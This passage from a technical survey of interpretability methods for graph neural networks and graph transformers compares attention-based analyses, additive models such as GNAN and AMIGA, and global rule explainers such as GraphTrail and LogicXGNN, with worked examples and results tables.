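Counting depends on how the model stores numbers. The proofs cover both exact real numbers and floating-point numbers, the rounded kind that computers use.

| Statement to decide at every node | Message passing only, exact numbers | GPS, exact numbers | GPS, floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
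| This atom has at least two oxygen neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some atom in the molecule is phosphorus | No | Yes | Yes |
| At least two atoms in the molecule are phosphorus | No | No | Yes |
| At least half of the atoms are carbon | No | Yes | No |

With exact numbers, attention computes weighted averages. If we place a second copy of a graph beside the first, the number of phosphorus atoms doubles but every average stays the same, so the model can compare proportions but cannot count. With rounding, the model can detect small fixed counts but cannot compare two large totals, because sums stop growing. For example, in a very low-precision number format, adding 0.25 repeatedly gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and then stays at 1 because the format cannot represent 1.25.

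These limits apply to rules that must hold for graphs of any size, so a real model may still compare two totals correctly on ordinary molecules. A graph-level readout that sums over nodes can also count without attention.

Global attention alone does not give a model the distance between two nodes. In a ring of 30 identical nodes and a ring of 60, every node has the same surroundings, and each kind of node makes up the same proportion of the graph. A lemma of Ahvonen and colleagues implies that GPS with exact numbers gives the same answer on both. But the greatest distance between nodes is 15 hops in the smaller ring and 30 in the larger, so without a positional encoding, the model cannot decide whether a graph contains two nodes more than 20 hops apart.

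### Attention Graphs

A transformer produces a separate table of attention weights for every head and every layer. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer.) El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combine them all into one table. They average over the $H$ heads in each layer and then multiply the layers together:

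$$A_\ell=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_{\ell h},\qquad A_{\text{total}}=A_2A_1.$$

For example, suppose that in the first layer node 2 gives nodes 1, 2 and 3 the weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in one head and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other. The averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows these averages alongside weights for the other nodes and for a second layer.

| Receiving node | Layer 1: weights on nodes 1, 2, 3 | Layer 2: weights on nodes 1, 2, 3 | Combined |
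|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.23, 0.38, 0.39 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.55 |

Node 1 never attends to node 3 directly. But in the second layer it gives node 2 a weight of 0.5, and node 2 gave node 3 a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, so the combined weight is $0.5\times0.6=0.30$.

El and colleagues applied this to seven node classification datasets, using models with one or two layers and one or two heads. One model could attend to every node but was biased towards nearby ones, and another had no such bias. To compare attention with the input graph, they kept only the largest combined weights, about as many as the graph had edges. The table gives results for two layers and two heads. Cora is a citation network in which linked papers usually share a topic. Texas and Wisconsin are networks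 of university web pages in which links mostly join pages of different types.

| | Cora | Texas | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with bias (%) | 86 | 75 | 78 |
| Accuracy without bias (%) | 69 | 77 | 81 |
| Match with real edges, with bias (F1, %) | 38 | 47 | 41 |
| Match with real edges, without bias (F1, %) | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 |

On the web pages, the two models were about equally accurate, but their attention patterns differed greatly. With the bias, nodes attended mostly to themselves and their neighbours. Without it, they gave neighbours and non-neighbours roughly equal weight, and a few "reference nodes" received high attention from all the others. Two models with similar accuracy may therefore need different explanations, even on the same data.

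The formula for the unbiased model contains neither edges nor positional encodings, so the model has little information from which to recover the graph. This helps explain the low match with the real edges. On Cora, the unbiased models scored between 0.13 and 0.38 per cent, while choosing pairs at random would score about 0.14 per cent.

El and colleagues suggest that the unbiased model classifies each node by comparing it with the reference nodes, but they did not remove those nodes to test this. On a fixed graph, the reference nodes could also act as constants, like the shared memories that Shirzad and Sutherland replaced with learned numbers.

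All the experiments are on node classification. In a graph-level task, the combined table would show how information reaches the node vectors but not how the readout processes them, so it would miss any interactions that arise in a deep readout.

### Attention is not the same as influence

The combined weights also leave out part of the model. Each layer adds the result of attention to the node's existing vector, which reaches the next layer through this "skip connection". Attention rollout, an earlier method that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, allows for this by averaging each attention table with the identity matrix $I$, in which every node attends only to itself:

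$$A_{\text{rollout}}=\tfrac12(A_2+I)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+I).$$

In the three-node example, this reduces node 3's weight for node 1 from 0.30 to 0.075. The model's attention is the same in both cases, and neither number reflects the content of the nodes' messages. If node 3's message is zero, or later layers discard it, node 3 has no influence, whatever its weight.

Researchers who study language models have long disputed whether attention counts as an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts how critics showed that different attention patterns can produce the same or almost the same predictions. This can easily happen in a molecule. If nodes 2 and 3 are carbon atoms with identical vectors, swapping their attention weights of 0.4 and 0.1 has no effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and proposed testing whether a given pattern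 is plausible under the model. Attention explained at least one graph network poorly in the Infection test, where Shin and colleagues found that averaged attention weights from GATv2 located the true path no better than random scores.

The most direct alternative is ablation, which means removing part of the model or the input and measuring how the output changes. Another is to compute gradients. These account for the skip connections and the readout but, like the measures of range, can miss a node whose complete removal would change the output.

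A further alternative is relevance propagation, the technique on which GNN-LRP builds. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its central requirement, that the shares $R_i^{(\ell)}$ in every layer $\ell$ add up to the prediction:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)}=f(x).$$

Raw attention weights do not meet this requirement. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed a version of relevance propagation for image transformers that accounts for both attention and skip connections, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026). Some early versions for transformers propagated relevance through attention but skipped the feed-forward blocks that then process each vector. Even a complete version produces one score per node, so, like Shapley values, it does not show which nodes matter only in combination.

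### Removing attention heads

Chakraborty and Minary used ablation to measure how easily users can interpret a graph transformer. Their method switches off one attention head at a time, by setting its output to zero, and records how much the model's error on graph $G$ increases:

$$\delta_h(G)=\text{loss without head }h-\text{loss with all heads}.$$

They derive two measures from this "head deviation". Specialization is the standard deviation of $\delta_h$ across all heads, which is high when a few heads matter much more than the rest. Focus measures whether the important heads attend to the same nodes. To compute it, they take the five heads with the largest $\delta_h$, list the 10 per cent of nodes that receive the most attention from each, and average the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of lists. In a molecule of 30 atoms, each list has three atoms, so two lists that share one atom have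 a similarity of 1/5.

The table gives medians for two graph-level tasks. DARTS-GT is the researchers' own transformer, in which an automated search chooses each layer's type of message passing. "Along edges" means nodes attend only to their neighbours.

| Task | Model | Attention | Specialization | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV inhibition | Plain transformer | Along edges | 0.00063 | 0.533 |
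| HIV inhibition | GPS | Along edges | 0.00004 | 0.573 |
| HIV inhibition | GPS | Global | 0.00009 | 0.111 |
| HIV inhibition | DARTS-GT | Along edges | 0.00124 | 0.555 |
| Peptides-struct | Plain transformer | Global | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Peptides-struct | GPS | Global | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Peptides-struct | DARTS-GT | Global | 0.044 | 0.129 |

Chakraborty and Minary conclude that DARTS-GT is the most consistently interpretable model, since it ranks first or second on both measures for both tasks. But the scores for global attention are low. Two random lists of 15 nodes from a 151-node peptide would have an average similarity of about 0.05, so the important heads in the plain transformer agree little more than they would by chance. A user therefore could not summarise these heads' attention as one small group of nodes.

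The high Focus scores for attention along edges may be misleading. As printed, the formula ranks nodes by a sum that equals 1 for every node with a neighbour, because each node's weights over its neighbours add up to 1. If the code follows this formula, rounding and node order determine the ranking.

Attention pictures are hard to interpret. For one peptide of 209 nodes, how widely a head spread its attention did not indicate how important the head was. In GPS, the most important head ($\delta=0.317$) concentrated its attention on one node, while a head with broad attention mattered about a third as much. In the plain transformer, a head with broad attention mattered more ($\delta=0.262$) than one that concentrated on a single node ($\delta=0.188$).

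Ablating heads shows which ones contribute to accuracy, but the method still chooses nodes by attention weight and does not remove those nodes to test their effect. In DARTS-GT, a message-passing network has also already mixed the information each node sends with its neighbours' features, so a highlighted node's contribution may come partly from the nodes around it. If two heads do the same job, removing only one may have no effect.

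### Searching for features in the node vectors

Research on language models has moved from attention weights to circuits, which are groups of components that carry out an identifiable calculation, and to features encoded in the model's internal vectors. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector $x$ as a combination of a few learned patterns:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

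TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers then examine which inputs activate each pattern.

A brief literature search found no 2026 study of circuits in a graph transformer, although one may exist. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, and *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studies both features and circuits, but the models in both papers take molecules as text strings rather than graphs.

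*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to the node vectors of GraphCast, a weather model with an internal graph neural network that covers the globe. Every node has a value for each feature the autoencoder finds, so the researchers can draw the feature as a world map. The map can show a pattern across the whole graph rather than only in a selected subgraph.

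*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studies a graph transformer that helps to design molecules. The researchers pool the vectors for all atoms into 256 numbers per molecule, compress these to 128 with an autoencoder, and check whether the 128 numbers correspond to chemical properties such as polarity. Because of the pooling, these features describe whole molecules and do not show which atoms produced them.

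Individual numbers in a node's vector rarely have a single meaning. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) studied how features share directions in the vectors of three message-passing architectures. The overlap changed with the length of the vectors, and sharper pooling reduced it. Finding a feature does not prove that the model uses it, so features need ablation tests as much as attention weights do.

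### Models whose functions we can plot

Instead of analysing a complicated model, we can train one simple enough to read. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, designed GNAN, which connects every pair of nodes but learns only functions of a single number. For node $i$ and feature $k$, it computes

$$[h_i]_k=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right)f_k(x_{jk}),$$

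where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from $i$. The function $f_k$ determines the effect of feature $k$, and $\rho$ how that effect changes with distance. A node-level prediction adds up $[h_i]_k$ over the features, and a graph-level prediction adds it up over all the nodes as well. For classification, a sigmoid then converts the total into a probability.

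The plots of $\rho$ and the $f_k$, together with a constant, are the entire model. For mutagenicity, the constant is −5.67, and the plots show that distant atoms contribute less, that calcium, sodium and lithium raise the score, and that nitrogen and phosphorus slightly lower it. A chemist who knows that one of these effects is wrong can correct the model.

GNAN can also represent a long-range rule that subgraphs capture poorly. Suppose $f$ is 1 for every node, and $\rho$ is 1 for distances above 20 and 0 otherwise. In a connected graph, the total is then positive exactly when some pair of nodes is more than 20 hops apart, and the plot of $\rho$ shows the rule as a step at 20. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did not test a task like this, so we don't know whether GNAN would learn such a step in training.

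In exchange, GNAN omits interactions between node features. With the edges fixed, each atom adds its own term to the total, and changing its features cannot alter another atom's term. The range before the sigmoid is zero by the graph-level measure of Bamberger and colleagues. An atom's effect depends on its distances to the other atoms but not on their types, so GNAN cannot treat an NO₂ group as more than separate nitrogen and oxygen atoms.

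Researchers disagree about whether GNAN also gives up accuracy. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found it best or second best on 9 of 13 tasks. It had the lowest error on all three properties from QM9, a small-molecule dataset they class as long-range, but its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, repeated several of these comparisons with their own settings. They also tested G-NAMRFF, a successor that replaces the distance function with a filter of limited reach, and their own model, AMIGA.

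| Task and measure | Best ordinary network | GNAN | G-NAMRFF | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Proteins, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| QM9 polarisability, error (lower is better) | 0.44 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 3.35 |
| QM9 dipole moment, error (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

All three ordinary networks in this comparison outperformed GNAN on every QM9 property. These results come from AMIGA's developers, whose model competes with GNAN, but AMIGA also fell well short of the ordinary networks on most real datasets.

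Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues identify three weaknesses in GNAN. One is that the number of nodes at each distance does not determine a graph's structure. For example, every node can have three neighbours and two nodes at distance two in each of two six-node graphs, although only one of the graphs contains triangles. If all the nodes have the same features, GNAN gives both graphs the same score.

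Multiplying $\rho$ by $f$ also mixes their effects. If $f(x)=3+x$ and $\rho(u)=2+u$, the product is $6+2x+3u+xu$, which combines a constant, a feature effect ($2x$), a distance effect ($3u$) and a joint effect ($xu$). Doubling $f$ and halving $\rho$ changes both plots but leaves every prediction the same, so the height of a single curve means little.

Their remaining criticism is that GNAN gives credit to irrelevant nodes. Suppose node $u$ has a feature effect of 1 and node $v$ has none, and $\rho$ is 1 within a node and 0.5 between the two. Adding up what each node receives gives $u$ a score of 1 and $v$ a score of 0.5. But the node importance formula that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use adds up what each node sends, which gives $u$ 1.5 and $v$ 0. The criticism therefore applies to scoring nodes by what they receive, rather than to GNAN itself.

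AMIGA replaces distances with motifs that occur unusually often in the training graphs. Each node $v$ has features $x_v$ and a list $c_v$ of how often it takes part in each motif, and the score is

$$s(G)=\beta_0+\sum_v\big[F(x_v)+S(c_v)+A(x_v)B(c_v)\big].$$

$F$, $S$, $A$ and $B$ are again sums of functions that we can plot. Centring these functions gives the effects of features, motifs and their combination unique values. For one molecule, the constant is 0.67, features add −0.70, motifs add 0.12 and combinations add −2.25, for a total of −2.16. Most of the combined effect comes from three bromine atoms in the same type of motif. On two synthetic tasks with known answers, AMIGA's node scores reached AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.94 and 0.72 for GNNExplainer on an ordinary network.

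The change makes AMIGA better at recognising local structure but removes the distance function that let GNAN describe a whole graph. Each term depends only on a node's features and the small motifs around it. If all nodes had identical features and the motifs had three nodes, AMIGA would give the same score to the two earlier trees with diameters of 20 and 25.

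## Rules and patterns that describe a whole classifier

GNAN and AMIGA are readable because their designers limited what they can compute. Most model-level methods instead use a generated graph, a list of patterns or a logical rule to describe how an existing network identifies each class. A chemist could then read one description of the mutagenic class instead of inspecting thousands of highlighted molecules.

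A description of a class could also include statements that a highlighted subgraph cannot express, such as "every node has an edge", "the graph has at least 15 nodes" or "the graph contains both of these groups, far apart". But each method can produce only certain kinds of statement, and some can only show a subgraph that graphs in the class tend to contain.

### Generating one graph for a class

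*XGNN* (2020) introduced a method that builds an explanation from scratch. A generator, itself a graph neural network, adds nodes or edges step by step. After each step, the model under study classifies the new graph $G_{t+1}$, and the generator receives a reward. *PAGE* (2022) gives the reward as

$$R_t=f_c(G_{t+1})+\lambda_1\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Rollout}_i(G_{t+1})+\lambda_2R_{t,r}.$$

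Here $f_c$ is the probability the model assigns to the class. The second term averages the results of $m$ trial continuations of the graph, which rewards steps that help only later. The third term rewards graphs that satisfy rules the user supplies, such as a limit on the number of bonds per atom. XGNN uses reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of which edge to add.

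The result is one example graph that the model assigns strongly to the class, and the user has to work out which of its properties matter. For instance, five connected red nodes satisfy the rule "at least as many red nodes as blue ones", but they also satisfy "contains a red node".

A graph can have a high probability and still be uninformative. For the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, Yue and colleagues show high-probability graphs in which almost every pair of nodes is joined, and others that are simple chains. Yu and Gao (2025) report in *MAGE* that XGNN often misses rings because it adds one atom at a time, so they build graphs from whole motifs instead. *XInsight* (2023) generates many graphs per class because the single graph with the highest reward cannot show the full range of a model's behaviour.

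Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, raise two more objections. A pattern that maximises the model's confidence may not separate the classes in real data. A single pattern may also not cover a whole class. For example, some mutagens differ from non-mutagens by their fused carbon rings, and others by an NO₂ group attached to a ring.

GNNAnatomy lets the user choose a group of graphs to explain. It describes each graph by the relative frequencies of 29 graphlets, which are all the connected shapes with three, four or five nodes. It then ranks the graphlets by how closely their frequency correlates with the model's output. Relative frequencies can show that a graph has a larger share of triangles, but not that it has at least two triangles, because doubling the count of every graphlet leaves the shares unchanged.

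A correlation does not show that the model uses a graphlet, so GNNAnatomy also uses a surrogate model to test what happens when the graphlet's frequency falls to zero. On MUTAG, the surrogate's class probabilities had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to those of the real model after a comparable change. This agreement is weaker than it appears, because probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32 also have a cosine similarity of 0.94 to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

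### Formulas over local explanations

Some classes depend on a combination of motifs. In BAMultiShapes, a synthetic graph-level dataset, each graph is a random network that may have any of three motifs (a house, a wheel and a grid) attached at random positions. The label is 1 if exactly two of the three are present. A subgraph explanation that shows a house and a grid cannot show that the wheel has to be absent.

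*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) introduced GLGExplainer, which expresses such combinations as Boolean formulas. It works in four steps:

1. A local explainer, usually PGExplainer, selects the important subgraphs in each input graph.
2. A neural network turns each subgraph into a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters.
3. Each input graph gets a list of the clusters to which its subgraphs belong.
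4. The method learns a formula for each class from these lists, using "and", "or" and "not".

If the clusters corresponded to the three motifs, the correct formula for label 1 would be

$$(H\land W\land\lnot G)\lor(H\land G\land\lnot W)\lor(W\land G\land\lnot H),$$

where $H$, $W$ and $G$ stand for house, wheel and grid. The paper reports formulas that agree perfectly with the known rules on synthetic data.

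In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce these results. On Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules, they traced part of the difference to the local explanations. The code that produced these explanations had excluded training molecules without an NO₂ or NH₂ group, the groups the method was supposed to discover. When all the molecules were included, the explanations became more varied and the formulas less accurate.

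The clusters were also mixed. In one run on MUTAG, five graphs drawn from a single cluster were of four different types. Users see one representative subgraph per cluster, and it may not resemble the others in it.

The formulas can also conflict. In a later comparison, GLGExplainer produced rules for Mutagenicity in which one class's pattern was part of the other's, so any molecule containing the larger pattern satisfied both rules.

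A more basic problem is that GLGExplainer works only from the local explainer's output. If the local explanations are minimal, the earlier proof about pooled explanations applies, so the rules "the graph has an edge" and "every node has an edge" produce the same formula. The formula agrees with the model on every graph because the local explainer has already run the model, but we cannot determine from it which rule the model follows.

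### Formulas over neighbourhoods

GraphTrail, the method of Armgaan and colleagues, uses computation trees instead of local explanations. In a message-passing network with $L$ layers, a node's final vector depends only on its computation tree, which lists all walks of up to $L$ steps from that node, so nodes with identical trees have identical vectors. Each node has one tree, so a graph with $n$ nodes has at most $n$ distinct trees, compared with up to $2^n$ subgraphs.

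For each distinct tree $i$, GraphTrail computes the vector $h_i$ once and counts how many nodes $C_G[i]$ in graph $G$ have that tree. With sum pooling, the vector for the whole graph is

$$h_G=\sum_i C_G[i]\,h_i.$$

GraphTrail can leave out any set of trees by dropping terms from this sum, without new message passing. This lets it estimate each tree's Shapley value, treating the model's performance over the whole dataset as the payoff. It then runs an evolutionary search for a short formula over the top-ranked trees that agrees with the model's predictions. The formula can use "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". Finally, GraphTrail displays each tree as the neighbourhood that most often produces it.

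The rule for MUTAG used ring structures and the nitro group, both of which chemists associate with mutagenicity. The rule for Mutagenicity included six of eight known toxic groups, although two of the six appeared only as partial structures.

The table gives fidelity, the share of graphs for which a formula and the model agree. NCI1 contains molecules tested for activity against cancer.

| Formula | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
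|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTrail | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GraphTrail with randomly chosen trees | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GLGExplainer | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GLGExplainer, one subgraph per cluster | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

GraphTrail has clearly higher fidelity than GLGExplainer except on MUTAG, where the test set has only about 38 molecules. But its rules disagree with the model on more than a quarter of the molecules in the two larger sets. Fidelity can also be high just because the model is easy to imitate. GraphTrail scored 1.00 on BAMultiShapes with a graph attention network, but that network was right only half the time and probably gave every graph the same label.

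Because the formula uses whole neighbourhoods, it can express "every". For example, a node without edges has a distinct computation tree with only a root, so "every node has an edge" can be written as "no node has this tree". The formula can also state that two groups occur together anywhere in the graph, so it can describe some of the joint effects that arise in a deep readout.

The way GraphTrail finally displays a rule can undo the first advantage. If it shows the lone root as a single node, the rule reads "the graph does not contain a node", which is false for every graph. Using whole neighbourhoods can also split a simple motif into many different trees. In a three-layer network, the nitrogen atom of an NO₂ group has a different tree whenever the molecule differs within three bonds of it, so "contains an NO₂ group" may require a long list of alternatives.

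Different subgraphs can also produce the same computation trees. If all nodes have the same features, every node in a ring of six has the same tree as every node in a ring of 30. Replacing one ring with the other in a rule would not change the rule's fidelity. Armgaan and colleagues call this a dilemma because computation trees are faithful to the model but hard for people to read.

The other main loss is the counts. $C_G[i]$ directly affects the model's output, but the formula records only whether it is zero. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that neither GraphTrail nor GLGExplainer can express how often a concept occurs. Because the count vectors already exist, a threshold such as "this tree occurs at least five times" seems a natural addition.

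### Testing rules in the form that users see

A rule can be accurate when it is evaluated on internal vectors or trees but fail when a user applies it with the subgraphs shown in the picture. *LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes data-grounded fidelity, which tests the final version of a rule. A prediction counts as correct only if the input graph satisfies exactly one class's rule and that class matches the model's output. The score weights classes equally, so always predicting the same class in a two-class task scores 50 per cent.

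Their own method, LogicXGNN, has three stages.

The first stage of LogicXGNN gives every node a code with two parts. The first part identifies the shape of the node's $L$-hop neighbourhood, ignoring features. The second part records whether each of a few entries in the node's own vector is above or below a threshold. A decision tree chooses these entries and their thresholds by finding the ones in the graph vectors that best separate the model's predicted classes.

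The second stage treats each code as a statement that is true of a graph if at least one of its nodes has that code. Another decision tree combines these statements into rules for the classes.

The third stage translates the codes back into node features. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with five small graphs and a one-layer network. Among nodes with a single neighbour, one code corresponds to nodes of type A and another to nodes of type B. The final rule in this example is

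$$\exists v\;\deg(v)=2\;\Rightarrow\;\text{label 1},\qquad\qquad \forall v\;\deg(v)\neq2\;\Rightarrow\;\text{label 0},$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of edges at node $v$. The right-hand rule applies to every node in the graph, so no highlighted subgraph could replace it.

Rules for real data are harder to read. For example, a simplified rule for Mutagenicity assigns a molecule to class 0 if it has pattern 20 but not pattern 2, or pattern 2 but not pattern 38. The user has to look up each pattern, but the rule shows that a pattern's absence can matter as much as its presence.

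The table gives data-grounded fidelity in per cent. BBBP concerns whether compounds enter the brain, and IMDB contains networks of film actors.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 31 | 80 | 83 |
| BBBP | no rule found | 50 | 85 |
| Mutagenicity | 39 | 66 | 81 |
| NCI1 | 10 | 60 | 74 |
| IMDB | 0 | 35 | 74 |

GraphTrail scores 50 per cent on BBBP because its rules there contained only chemically impossible subgraphs, which matched no compound, so every compound fell into the same class by default. GLGExplainer scores below 50 per cent because many graphs satisfy the rules for both classes or for neither. On Mutagenicity, the introduction to *LOGICXGNN* describes all of GraphTrail's subgraphs as invalid, but a table in the same paper gives an average of 62 per cent valid.

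LogicXGNN also took about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity, compared with over five hours for GraphTrail. On three large social-network datasets, the other two methods did not finish within 12 hours. LogicXGNN reached 87 per cent on Reddit, but only 60 per cent on Twitch and 65 per cent on GitHub. Its explanations are not fully stable, as only about two thirds of the subgraphs for Mutagenicity recurred across runs.

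Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovers the complete rule for BAMultiShapes when its decision tree has ten levels. They give the correct rule as "house and wheel, or house and grid, or wheel and grid". But Armgaan and colleagues describe graphs with all three motifs as belonging to the other class. If so, the recovered rule would mislabel those graphs unless it also excluded the third motif.

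GraphTrail and LogicXGNN both rely on small receptive fields. In a graph transformer, the computation trees cover the whole graph and rarely recur. With global attention, distant parts of the graph can put two nodes with identical neighbourhoods on different sides of a threshold. Neighbourhood features cannot explain that difference, although Geng and colleagues argue that LogicXGNN applies to any architecture.

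### Ranked subgraphs and searchable patterns

Some self-explainable GNNs learn prototypes during training, which are typical patterns for each class. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* that researchers had tested the prototypes of two such models, ProtGNN and PGIB, only on individual predictions. They therefore tested whether the prototypes also explain whole classes, and compared them with their own model, GraphOracle.

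GraphOracle collects subgraphs by random walks of nine or ten steps, starting from well-connected nodes. It computes a vector $z$ for every input graph $G$ and every subgraph $S_j$, and measures how close they are:

$$\psi(G,S_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G-z_{S_j}\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right).$$

These similarities are the only input to the final classifier. The weights in its last layer explain the classifier by ranking the subgraphs for each class. A training penalty favors subgraphs that each clearly indicate one class.

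For the test, Liu and colleagues selected the half of the subgraphs or prototypes whose weights differed most between classes. They measured how far the probability of the correct class fell when they removed this half, then subtracted how far it fell when they kept only this half. A faithful explanation should give a large positive difference. The table gives the results in percentage points. The BACE dataset contains inhibitors of a human enzyme.

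| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.5 | −21.9 | 32.7 |
| Mutagenicity | −0.1 | −10.2 | 20.9 |
| BACE | 4.3 | 3.9 | 26.2 |
| BA-2Motif | −4.6 | −1.3 | 26.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prototypes in the two earlier models, ProtGNN and PGIB, do not faithfully explain the classes. On Mutagenicity, ProtGNN's predictions barely changed when they removed the selected half of the prototypes or when they kept only that half, so the prototypes appear to be interchangeable. PGIB also feeds its classifier a subgraph chosen separately for each input, and its predictions depend mainly on that subgraph.

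The comparison favours GraphOracle because the test removes the similarities, and GraphOracle's classifier depends entirely on them. PGIB's accuracy on BA-2Motif was also only 54 per cent, so it had not learned a good rule to explain. GraphOracle's weights may be misleading too. It usually worked best with two layers after the similarities, and the first of these mixes all the subgraphs, so a weight in the last layer no longer corresponds to a single subgraph.

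GraphOracle can describe a class only by the subgraphs its members resemble. Its top subgraph for mutagenic molecules was the NO₂ group, but for non-mutagenic ones it was a carbon chain, which does not make a molecule safe. Those molecules are presumably safe because they lack toxic groups, which a ranked list of subgraphs cannot express.

*View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) connects the explanation of a class to individual predictions. Its method, GVEX, produces a two-tier view for each class. The lower tier contains explanation subgraphs from individual graphs, and the upper tier contains a few patterns that summarise them.

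GVEX first selects nodes that have a strong and varied influence on the model. It then finds patterns that together cover all the selected nodes. The user can set a minimum and maximum number of nodes for each class so one class doesn't dominate the explanation. Finding the best explanation is computationally intractable in general, but the main algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least half the best possible score.

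In an example with two mutagens and two non-mutagens, removing the explanation subgraphs from the mutagens changed the model's prediction. One pattern occurred in both mutagens and in neither non-mutagen. Surprisingly, the patterns for the non-mutagens were known toxic groups too. An analyst can investigate this by searching the data for every non-mutagen that contains such a group.

The patterns only describe what graphs contain, but users can search them to check whether a pattern is missing from a class, how often it occurs, or whether it usually occurs alongside another. These are facts about the data, and the model might not use them.

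### Logics that can count

A single subgraph cannot express "at least two" or "either", so rules that use them require a richer language. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) gives an example from node classification in which an account is fraudulent if it sends money to at least two accounts, each either business or personal, that send money to a known criminal account.

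The implemented language has only "and" and "there is". It can describe an account that pays one suspicious business account and one suspicious personal account, but it misses a fraudster who pays two business accounts. The full language, with counting, "or" and "not", remains future work.

Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, use a language that does include counting. They train decision trees to imitate a graph neural network, and each test in a tree is a formula in an extension of the logic C². This logic allows only two variables, $x$ and $y$, but a formula can reuse them and can include "there are at least $k$". For example, the formula

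$$\exists^{\geq2}x\,\big(\mathrm{N}(x)\land\exists^{\geq2}y\,(E(x,y)\land\mathrm{O}(y))\big)$$

is true if a molecule has at least two nitrogen atoms that are each bonded to at least two oxygen atoms.

In the AIDS dataset of compounds tested against HIV, the dual-channel GNN found a rule based on whether a compound has more than about 14 atoms. In C², this rule is a single statement, $\exists^{\geq15}x\,(x=x)$. A formula over neighbourhoods would have to approximate it with structures that happen to be common in larger molecules.

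Pluska and colleagues found that their trees were about as accurate as the original networks, and more accurate when C² could express the true rule. This makes the trees attractive replacements for the networks. But a tree that is more accurate than the network must disagree with it on some graphs, so it does not explain what the network did on those graphs.

The table compares what different kinds of explanation can express. "Shown" means that an example graph can display the property without indicating that the property matters.

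| Statement | Generated graph (XGNN) | Formula over local explanations (GLGExplainer) | Formula over neighbourhoods (GraphTrail, LogicXGNN) | C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO₂ and NH₂ groups are both present | Shown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is no NO₂ group | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every node has an edge | Shown | Depends on the explainer | Yes | Yes |
| There are at least 15 nodes | Shown | No | No | Yes |
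| There are at least as many red nodes as blue ones | Shown | No | No | No |
| Some connected pair of nodes is more than 20 hops apart | Shown | No | No | No |

C² can compare a total only with a fixed number, so it cannot compare two totals that may both grow without limit. The linear rule in a dual-channel GNN can make this comparison, but it ignores the edges.

C² cannot express the last statement for much the same reason that GPS could not distinguish a ring of 30 nodes from a ring of 60. Because C² can count nodes, the two graphs compared here must be the same size, so one is a ring of 60 identical nodes and the other is two separate rings of 30. Every C² formula has the same truth value on both graphs, although only the large ring has nodes that are connected by a path but more than 20 hops apart.

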